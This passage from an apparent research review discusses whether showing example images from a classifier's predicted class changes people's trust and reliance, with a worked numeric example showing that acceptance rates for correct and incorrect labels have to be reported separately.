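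Evidence also suggests that whether examples raise trust depends on what they show. Comparative examples on QuickDraw did not always improve opinions of the network, possibly because they revealed its weaknesses. In the same experiments that found greater tolerance of errors, trust fell once the error rate rose above about 4%. Borowski and colleagues' participants were more confident with photographs, but they were also more accurate, so the extra confidence was justified. Kim and colleagues' prototypes improved performance without changing people's preferences. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that results are generally mixed on whether explanations help people rely on an AI system at the right times.

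Users can make better decisions without understanding the classifier's decisions any better. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and users accept 80% of its labels without being able to tell which are wrong. They make the right choice, accepting a correct label or rejecting a wrong one, in 74 cases. If seeing attractive samples leads them to accept 90% of labels, equally for right and wrong ones, the number rises to 82. If the classifier labels only 40 of 100 correctly, the same increase in acceptance reduces the right choices from 44 to 42. In both cases the samples changed only how often people agreed with the classifier. An experiment therefore has to report acceptance separately for correct and incorrect labels.

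What people know about a model may have little effect on how much they trust it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Partly for this reason, the researchers asked participants about relevant attributes instead of trust.

Class samples carry a particular risk because they look equally good whether the label is right or wrong. If a classifier labels a photograph of a Siamese cat "Birman", a user who carefully compares the photograph with sampled Birmans might notice that the cat lacks white paws and reject the label. The samples would have helped the user check the label, especially if the user didn't know what a Birman looks like, but they wouldn't have shown how the classifier chose it.
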